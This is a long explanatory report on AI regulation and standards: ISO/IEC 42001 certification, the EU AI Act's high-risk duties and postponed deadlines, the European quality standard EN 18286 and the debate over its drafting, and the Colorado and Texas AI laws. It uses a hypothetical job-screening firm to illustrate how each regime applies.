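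One argument for certification is that auditors must do more than read policies. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the firm has identified the controls it needs and whether it has achieved its objectives. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the audit team must be able to trace them to the part of the management system responsible. Records are also useful in themselves, because without one an outsider cannot tell whether a bias test took place. *A blueprint has to choose* (Saxton, 2026) describes adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as building a management system and keeping it running after the consultants have gone.

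This is a fair answer to the charge that a firm can buy a folder of policies and then ignore it. It is a weaker answer to the charge that a firm can set lenient limits, because auditors have no outside figure for acceptable bias to compare those limits with. A sceptical auditor might question a very generous limit, but would find little in the standard to support the objection.

Japan AISI also points out that AI services keep changing, while conventional assessments are one-off. It concludes that certification of the management system alone cannot show that an organisation governs its AI adequately. Yearly surveillance audits help, and certified firms must promptly report changes that could affect their management system. The examples in the rules include new owners, new managers and major changes to processes, but not a new version of a model. The screening firm could therefore replace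 its model several times between audits without the auditors looking at any of the replacements.

One proposed remedy is to assess the organisation and its technology together. In a white paper that Japan AISI describes, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY suggested auditing the main clauses of a privacy standard in the usual way, while assessing the controls in its annex under the stricter rules for certifying products. They thought the same approach could work for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and the IEC are also preparing ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for assessing AI systems themselves. Japan AISI expects assessors to combine it with more specific standards for testing AI rather than use it directly.

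## The EU AI Act's compliance requirements

The EU AI Act is binding law, so a company within its scope cannot choose which provisions to follow, as it can with the NIST framework, or which products to submit, as it can with ISO/IEC 42001. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that when the EU passed the Act in 2024, most regulators were still issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

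The Act's method comes from product safety. Manufacturers must show that a lift or a medical device meets certain legal requirements before they sell it in the EU. The Act extends this system to AI, according to *prEN 18286*, a draft from the European standards body CEN. The Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, as well as physical injury. Rights fit the product-safety model less easily. An engineer can test a lift's brake by adding weight until it slips, but no equivalent test settles whether hiring software treats women fairly.

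### Providers and deployers

Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system in its work. The firm that sells the job-screening software is the provider, and each employer that uses it is a deployer. The Act can apply to both even if they are based outside the EU. An American firm must comply if it sells the software to a Dutch employer, and an American employer must comply if it uses the software's rankings in the EU. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* lists exclusions, including systems solely for scientific research and the testing of systems before they go on sale.

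A deployer can become a provider by giving an AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that buys a general chatbot and instructs it to rank job applicants takes on a provider's duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the chatbot's original provider must then share its documentation, explain known failures and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

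### The categories

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview, from the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk.

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work; apps that "undress" people in photos | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way |
| High-risk | CV-sorting software; credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | The provider and deployer have the Act's fullest set of duties |
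| Transparency | Chatbots; generated images, audio and video | People must be able to learn that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | The Act adds almost no duties |

A system can fall under both the high-risk and the transparency rules. Providers and deployers of systems in every category must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since July 2026 they need not guarantee any particular level of it. General product-safety law still covers products outside the high-risk category. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

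A system's category depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider designs and markets it for. The screening firm could build three products on the same underlying model. It would have almost no duties under the Act for one that sorts customers' emails. One that sorts job applications would be high-risk, and one that infers interviewees' emotions from video could well break the ban on emotion recognition at work.

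A system can be high-risk by either of two routes, each tied to an annex of the Act. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk under this route if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the law covering the product requires an outside body to assess that product. The 2026 amendments excluded software that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that plans a lift's stops to save energy would therefore usually be excluded, while software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would be high-risk.

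Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out an exception: a listed system is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, the system must have a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, or preparing for a later assessment.

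The derogation never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. Software that ranks applicants does this, so the screening firm cannot rely on the derogation. Having a recruiter confirm every rejection would not help, because human involvement has no effect on the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. A provider that relies on the derogation must document its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to authorities on request.

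### What the provider must do before release

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risk throughout a system's life. The steps on the European Commission's *Article 9* page are close to those of NIST and ISO 31000, but the provider must treat risks in a set order. It must first remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards for the remaining risks, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider therefore can't rely on a warning to address a risk that it could have fixed through design.

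The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 gives no figure and does not specify who judges. In practice, the screening firm would first set its own limit on bias, as it would under the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Under the Act, however, a public authority can later disagree with the firm's judgement and fine it.

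The Act's data rules are stricter than those of ISO/IEC 42001, which only requires data to meet the firm's own requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and the people concerned, so American CVs alone would be poor training data for a model that screens applicants in Germany. The firm must look for bias in the data and take measures against it, and a separate provision governs its use of sensitive personal data for this purpose.

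Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, including the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software and hardware. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it is running. If an applicant complained a year later, good logs could help an investigator work out what the software had done with the application.

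Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer much of this information in instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it could cause harm. An employer would need to know, for instance, that the screening software performs poorly on applicants who have changed careers.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five things the overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For biometric identification, two people must verify a match before the deployer acts on it, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes. The screening firm might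 show recruiters the reasons for each ranking and let them reverse it, but design alone can't guarantee that a recruiter with 400 applications to process would do so.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but again sets no numerical threshold. A system that meets the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for digital products can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirement.

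Finally, the provider needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for carrying out all these duties. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists 13 elements, from testing procedures to who is accountable for what. Much of this would be familiar to a firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the system must ensure compliance with the Act, whereas the ISO standard lets the firm set more of its own goals. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) introduces a new European standard for Article 17.

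### What the deployer must do

An employer that uses the screening software must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the software performs and keep its logs. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. An applicant can ask for an explanation of a decision based mainly on the system's output if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

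Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a high-risk system. They describe how they will use it, which groups it could affect, what harm it might cause and what they would do if that harm occurred, and they notify the authority of the results. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. A city council that screened applicants with the software would need to do the assessment, but an ordinary supermarket chain would not, even if it rejected far more people.

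A deployer may have already done part of the work in its data-protection impact assessment, and can refer to that assessment or copy in the relevant parts. The European Union has told the Commission's AI Office to write a questionnaire for the rest.

### Conformity assessment and monitoring

Before releasing a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For most Annex III systems, including hiring software, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the system in the EU database.

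Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. When one is involved, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and later checks that the provider is maintaining the quality system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment required by the law covering that product, with the Act's requirements added.

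The screening firm can therefore put its software on the EU market without an outside review. The law is less strict here than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which requires an independent audit. However, the firm's declaration covers the system being sold, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. A provider must also repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which may in some cases include replacing the underlying model.

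A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the requirements the standard covers as met unless someone shows otherwise.

After release, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. A provider that learns of a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law that the system caused, must report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

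### Who checks, and the fines

National market surveillance authorities do most of the compliance checking. They can demand documents, investigate, and order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. Under the Council of the EU's text of the 2024 Act, existing financial regulators normally take this role for banks and insurers. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the relevant authority.

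The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, directly supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also directly supervises systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If the screening firm builds on another company's model, a national authority supervises it, but if the model's developer sells a rival screening product, the AI Office will usually supervise that developer. The same duties would apply to both companies, but the two supervisors might not enforce them equally strictly.

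The fines depend on the breach and the size of the company. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, for breaches of most other duties. The limit for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, according to *Art. 99 AI Act* by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy.

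For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two values applies. Suppose the screening firm has 80 staff and a turnover of €20 million, and it sells its software without the required bias checks. It could pay at most €600,000, which is 3% of its turnover. A large rival with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million for the same breach. These are maximums, and authorities must consider the seriousness and consequences of the breach.

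### Why the dates moved

The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; staff training in AI |
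| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; marking of generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

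The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. Both deadlines passed without the standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then only the standard on quality management was out. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. EU legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs more than was justified.

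The case for a delay is reasonable because, without standards, each provider would have had to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed. But the people the Act is supposed to protect will wait longer for its safeguards. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again. White & Case notes that the extra time does little to reduce the work.

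The delay did not suspend the prohibitions or the rules for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), and most transparency duties began in August 2026 as planned. If the screening firm also sells a chatbot that arranges interviews, the chatbot must already tell applicants that they are dealing with a machine. The high-risk duties do not apply to the firm's screening software until December 2027, although data-protection and discrimination law already apply to it.

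If a firm puts the first copy of a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to that design. Firms often retrain hiring models, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

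### Do fixed lists misjudge risk?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a crude measure of danger. Software that helps cafés fill a few weekend jobs and software that rejects 100,000 applicants a year for national retailers both count as high-risk, because both rank job applicants. Other systems can do serious harm without appearing on the list. In its amending regulation, the European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias could restrict people's rights. Legislators discussed these tools among systems outside the high-risk category. They allowed providers to use sensitive data to check the tools for bias, but did not require the checks.

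The argument for fixed lists is that they give legal certainty. The screening firm can learn that its product is high-risk before spending money on development, and its competitors should get the same answer in all 27 member states. If the Act used a case-by-case test, each provider would assess its own product and have a financial reason to find the risk low. The lists can also change, and the Commission must consider every year whether to amend Annex III (European Commission, 2025).

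So far the lists have provided less certainty than this defence suggests. Legislators rewrote the definition of a safety component in 2026 because providers could not tell what it covered. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but released a draft only in May and took comments until 23 July. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft treats more AI in regulated products as high-risk than businesses may have assumed, and that the derogation for Annex III systems may be narrower than many providers expect. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that even the final guidelines will not be binding until the EU's Court of Justice affirms them.

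Most of this doubt concerns borderline cases, which do not include software that ranks job applicants. The Act also reduces the burden of listing too many uses by letting providers adapt their tests to the system's purpose and their quality management to the size of the company. The café product would still need a good deal of work, but less than the retailers' product. Leaving a harmful use off the list is a more serious error. The provider of a biased permit-scoring tool has none of the high-risk duties, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on other laws until someone adds the tool to Annex III.

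## The European quality standard EN 18286 and the gap it fills

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. ISO and the IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, their management-system standard for AI, about six months before the EU passed the Act, so the EU could have let firms use it to comply. Instead, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard, EN 18286, and published it in July 2026. The reasons for writing a new standard help show whether a global standard can serve a regional law.

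### From request to citation

Since 1985 the EU has kept most technical detail out of its product laws, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Legislators write essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out how to achieve it. For AI, that work falls to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.

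| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for a standard | May 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 write the text | A working group led by Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms |
| Public enquiry | Anyone can comment through a national standards body | Opened 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | The national standards bodies approve or reject the text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
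| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission assesses the standard and lists it in the Official Journal | Applicable from 14 October 2026 |

The date of the vote comes from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation. The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, nearly three and a half years after its first request.

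The Commission does not draft standards, but seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers and advise the experts on what the Act means. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, some from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reviewed every draft. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the drafts fitted together.

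The Commission assesses a finished standard against a checklist. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to reproduce the tests. The requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. This last criterion suits a physical product such as a lift better than a quality management system. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses on competence and resources, partly because Article 17 covers resources, so the Commission presumably applied the checklist with some flexibility.

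Even after the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that it falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption is worth

Suppose a Dutch inspector asks the job-screening firm to show that its quality management system meets Article 17. Without a harmonised standard, the firm would have to argue that its own procedures were good enough for each of the article's 13 elements, and a German inspector might later disagree. If the firm follows EN 18286, both inspectors must presume that it meets the elements the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary, such as records showing that staff skipped a required review. The firm does not need a certificate for this, because providers of hiring software assess their own conformity.

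An annex to CEN's October 2025 draft lists what the standard is meant to cover, including all 13 elements of Article 17, the duty to monitor a system after release, and the basic duty to prepare technical documentation. CEN could still change the text after the enquiry, so the published version may differ in detail. For example, the abstract reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the standard as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems, whereas the draft's scope simply referred to organisations that provide AI.

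Under the annex, the presumption of conformity covers the risk management element only if the firm has a risk management system that complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 does not supply one. The annex also leaves out the rule that a provider's quality management should be proportionate to its size. The presumption does not cover the quality of the software, so an authority can act under Article 10 if it finds that the screening firm trained its model on unrepresentative data, however good the firm's procedures are.

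In its revised request to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission describes the Act's presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The Commission has nevertheless treated Article 17 as something a harmonised standard can cover, and it cited a standard written for that purpose. The request's wording could matter if a provider had to defend its reliance on EN 18286 in court.

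### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard unchanged, or adapt one, instead of writing a harmonised standard themselves. The European Commission therefore assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

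Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation considers risk in relation to its own objectives. The draft of EN 18286 instead follows the AI Act's definition of risk, and its definition of harm covers damage to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, and damage to property or the environment. To judge the severity of a risk to rights, the provider considers how many people it affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether those people are children or others at disproportionate risk.

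For example, suppose the screening software tends to reject people who took a year off work for cancer treatment. This affects about 30 qualified applicants a year, no customer has noticed, and fixing it would cost €200,000. A firm that cares mainly about growth and customer satisfaction might rate this as a low risk to its objectives. Under the European definition, neither the cost of the fix nor the fact that customers haven't noticed would lower the rating. The small number of applicants would count towards a lower rating, but the firm would also have to consider how missing out on a job affects someone who has just recovered from cancer.

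ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to assess a system's effects on individuals and groups, so the firm cannot simply ignore these applicants. A conscientious firm could make fair treatment one of its objectives and might well repair the software. But a firm could also give fairness little weight and still meet the standard, and a law that protects applicants cannot leave that choice to the firm.

The two systems also have different purposes. ISO 9001, the general quality standard, defines quality partly by customers' expectations, while the draft of EN 18286 defines it as compliance with the Act. An employer might like software that rejects applicants quickly and cheaply, but under the draft its satisfaction would not count toward the software's quality.

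ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation, while the Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system. EN 18286 only partly closes this gap, because it is also a management standard. The provider's main documentation must be common to all the AI systems it covers. But the draft defines the scope of quality management as a set of AI systems and requires someone to be responsible for each one. Whenever the provider adds or substantially modifies a system, it must also consider whether its procedures still suit that system.

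This makes it harder for a firm to benefit from a narrow scope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the screening firm could have certified only its interview-scheduling chatbot. It could also leave its ranking software out of an EN 18286 system, but it would then be breaking the law, because the software would lack the quality management that Article 17 requires.

### What a certified firm can reuse

For a firm that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says, "This standard changes everything." The drafters adapted ISO/IEC 42001's text on the duties of top managers, the organisation's policy and objectives, and a channel for staff to report concerns. They copied its text on documenting nonconformities word for word.

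| Part of the system | What a certified firm already has | What it would add under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A policy, assigned roles and training records | One specific role responsible for approving measures against risk |
| Legal duties | A list of the laws that apply to it | A written strategy for complying with each requirement of the Act |
| Risk | An assessment based on its own criteria | An assessment of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
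| Scope | The systems and activities it chose to certify | Any high-risk system it had left out |
| After release | The monitoring it planned for itself | Monitoring and incident reports that meet the Act's requirements |
| Failures | Records of what went wrong and how it responded | A check on whether the same failure affects its other AI systems |

The compliance strategy is probably the largest addition to the paperwork. For each of the Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight or accuracy, the provider can use a harmonised standard, a Commission specification, another standard, or its own method. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that it meets the requirement. A firm can therefore still use an international standard that the EU has not cited, but it has to do more to prove that the standard is good enough.

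CEN's draft includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The planning and support clauses match clauses of the same name, and the clause on management responsibility matches the one on leadership. The table lists no counterpart for the compliance strategy or for the clause on operating and monitoring a system after release. A firm could use the annex to find related clauses in the two standards, but the annex compares headings and does not list which records would satisfy both. For instance, it pairs "Product realization" with "Operation", but the European clause contains material on testing and data that the firm would need to compare line by line.

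The draft of EN 18286 sets no limit on bias or error either, and it notes that severity need not be expressed as a number, so the screening firm would still choose its own limit.

### The standards still missing

EN 18286 is the first of a set of standards for high-risk AI. The draft names the main ones that were to accompany it:

| Subject | Articles of the Act | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
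| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |

JTC 21 is also preparing a standard on conformity assessment and several supporting ones, including prEN 18283 on bias. None of these had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act.

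The gaps limit what a provider can do with EN 18286 today. The screening firm can appoint people, write procedures and decide who approves a release. But for the risk-management step, it needs a system that complies with Article 9, and there is no harmonised standard for one. The firm can devise and justify its own method in time for the December 2027 deadline, but it may have to redo some of that work when the standard appears.

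In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, aimed at making the key standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They would also publish the standard without a formal vote if the response to a public enquiry was positive.

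The Act also allows the European Commission to fill the gaps itself by adopting "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to do so, though it was considering guidance for providers and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its caution is understandable, since it would need much of the same technical expertise as JTC 21 and could end up with a text that competes with JTC 21's.

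JTC 21 still draws on international standards work. Its drafts on logging (prEN ISO/IEC 24970) and on evaluating language-processing systems (prEN ISO/IEC 23282) are joint texts with ISO and the IEC. A method for logging events can be much the same in different countries, but a standard that must also settle whose interests count when assessing risk is harder to share, because the answer depends on the law the standard supports.

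### Who writes the rules

Some of the choices in these standards are political. The European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how firms should design and use high-risk systems.

One annex of the draft EN 18286, for example, recommends that providers consult the people a system could harm, including when they decide how much risk is acceptable. The drafters wrote "should", which marks a recommendation in standards, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. The screening firm can therefore follow the standard without speaking to any job applicants. There may be good reasons to make consultation optional, such as the cost to small firms, but a legislature would normally discuss them in public.

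The Ombudsman was responding to a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil-society group. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that outsiders cannot see who is involved. It wanted the public to have access to minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name the clients they represent. It also argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the process of writing them should be open too.

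The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that sell standards. In 2024 the Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. It had not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026.

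The Commission also defended the role of industry. Someone has to turn a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into a test that engineers can run, and many of the people able to do so are employed by companies that build AI, which will also be the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, such a rule would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems.

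This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does little to justify keeping their participation private, since requiring experts to name their employers wouldn't force anyone to leave the committee. The code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission responded to the question of disclosure by saying that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

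The secrecy also makes the charge of corporate dominance hard to test. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. If that is right, the complaint overstates the imbalance in numbers. But the results can only be read with a login, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A count of experts also does not measure who writes the text, since an employee whose company pays for the work can attend more meetings than a volunteer.

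Public money offsets some of this difference. The Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission accepts that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports on proposals from October 2026 to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say.

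The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and suggested how. The Ombudsman announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

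The request matters most for the six delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC say the process is still open because the working groups see each draft and anyone can comment during the enquiry. But if CEN-CENELEC skip the formal vote, they will deal with those comments in the next version of the standard. A trade union that found a serious flaw in one of these drafts might not see it corrected until the second edition, after firms had built their systems around the first.

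## American state laws that borrow from voluntary frameworks

Some American states have named existing frameworks in their statutes, rather than commissioning a new standard as the EU did to support its AI law. An organisation that follows one of these frameworks may gain a safe harbour, a legal protection such as a defence in court. The frameworks remain voluntary, but an organisation that follows none of them gives up this protection.

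Colorado passed a prominent law of this kind in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 before anyone had enforced it. Texas passed a narrower one in 2025.

### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about Colorado residents in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. That term included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so a company could breach its duty without meaning to discriminate.

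Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, although many with fewer than 50 employees were exempt. The programme had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, its AI systems, its data, and the guidance in the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act.

A law can turn voluntary guidance into something close to a duty. Suppose an employer in Denver with 300 staff used job-screening software. Colorado's act did not require it to adopt the NIST framework, but the state's attorney general could demand to see its risk-management policy. If the employer had no inventory of its AI systems and no record of a bias test, the attorney general could cite the framework as evidence that a reasonable programme would include both. The employer might have had to explain to a court why it had skipped outcomes that NIST treats as optional.

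A deployer that met all its duties under the act, including yearly impact assessments and notices to the people affected, gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Developers could gain the same presumption without following a framework, mainly by documenting their systems and disclosing risks.

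The act also let deployers reuse an impact assessment they had completed for another law, if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one Colorado required. The same evidence would then have served both laws, though the attorney general and the deployer might have disagreed about what was similar enough.

### A defence for companies that found their own mistakes

The act's second protection was an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the violation took place. To use it, a company had to prove that it had:

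- discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then corrected it; and
- otherwise complied with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one the attorney general had designated.

Following a framework was therefore not enough to secure the defence. If a newspaper exposed the bias in the Denver employer's software before the employer found it, the employer could not use the defence. The defence also applied only to enforcement by the attorney general, so it would not have protected the employer against a rejected applicant who sued under discrimination law.

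Legislators joined the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with "or" in the rule on risk-management programmes, but with "and" in the defence. Under a literal reading, an employer that followed only the NIST framework could have had a reasonable programme and still failed the first version of the defence. It is also unclear how a company would prove that it complied with the NIST framework, since nobody certifies compliance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have been easier to show a court, if its scope included the screening software.

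Both the programme rule and the defence referred to the latest version of the NIST framework. This would have kept the law up to date, but it would also have given a federal agency some control over the law. NIST's current revision, for example, could have changed Colorado companies' obligations without a vote in Colorado.

Byte Back (2024), a law blog, explained that legislators designed the two protections to encourage companies to deal with risks early. The incentive makes sense because a company that never looks for bias has nothing to disclose, so punishing every discovery would discourage companies from looking. The frameworks set no limit on bias, but that matters less here because a company could use the defence only after correcting the violation.

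### What Texas requires

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas act on 22 June 2025, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans specific misuses of AI, such as developing or deploying it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. Under the act, unequal results alone do not prove an intent to discriminate. The act has no general duty of care.

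The Texas rule is much lighter for the screening firm. If flawed training data led its software to reject too many qualified women, the firm could have been liable under Colorado's 2024 act but probably would not be under the Texas one. Other discrimination laws would still apply in both states.

A Texas defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through any of the following:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred;
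- testing, including adversarial testing;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

Only the last of these depends on a framework, so a company that found the violation through testing could use the defence without following one. Unlike Colorado's, the Texas defence does not require the company to have corrected the violation. Under a separate provision, the attorney general must send a written notice and wait 60 days, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies where necessary. A company that does not fix a violation can face a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if it was curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if it was not.

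Texas's rules on proof also favour the defendant. Texas presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whereas a Colorado company had to qualify for that presumption. The difference may matter little in practice, because most of the Texas bans depend on intent. Colorado expressly required the company to prove its defence. The Texas provision does not assign the burden of proof, although courts normally expect a defendant to prove the facts behind a defence.

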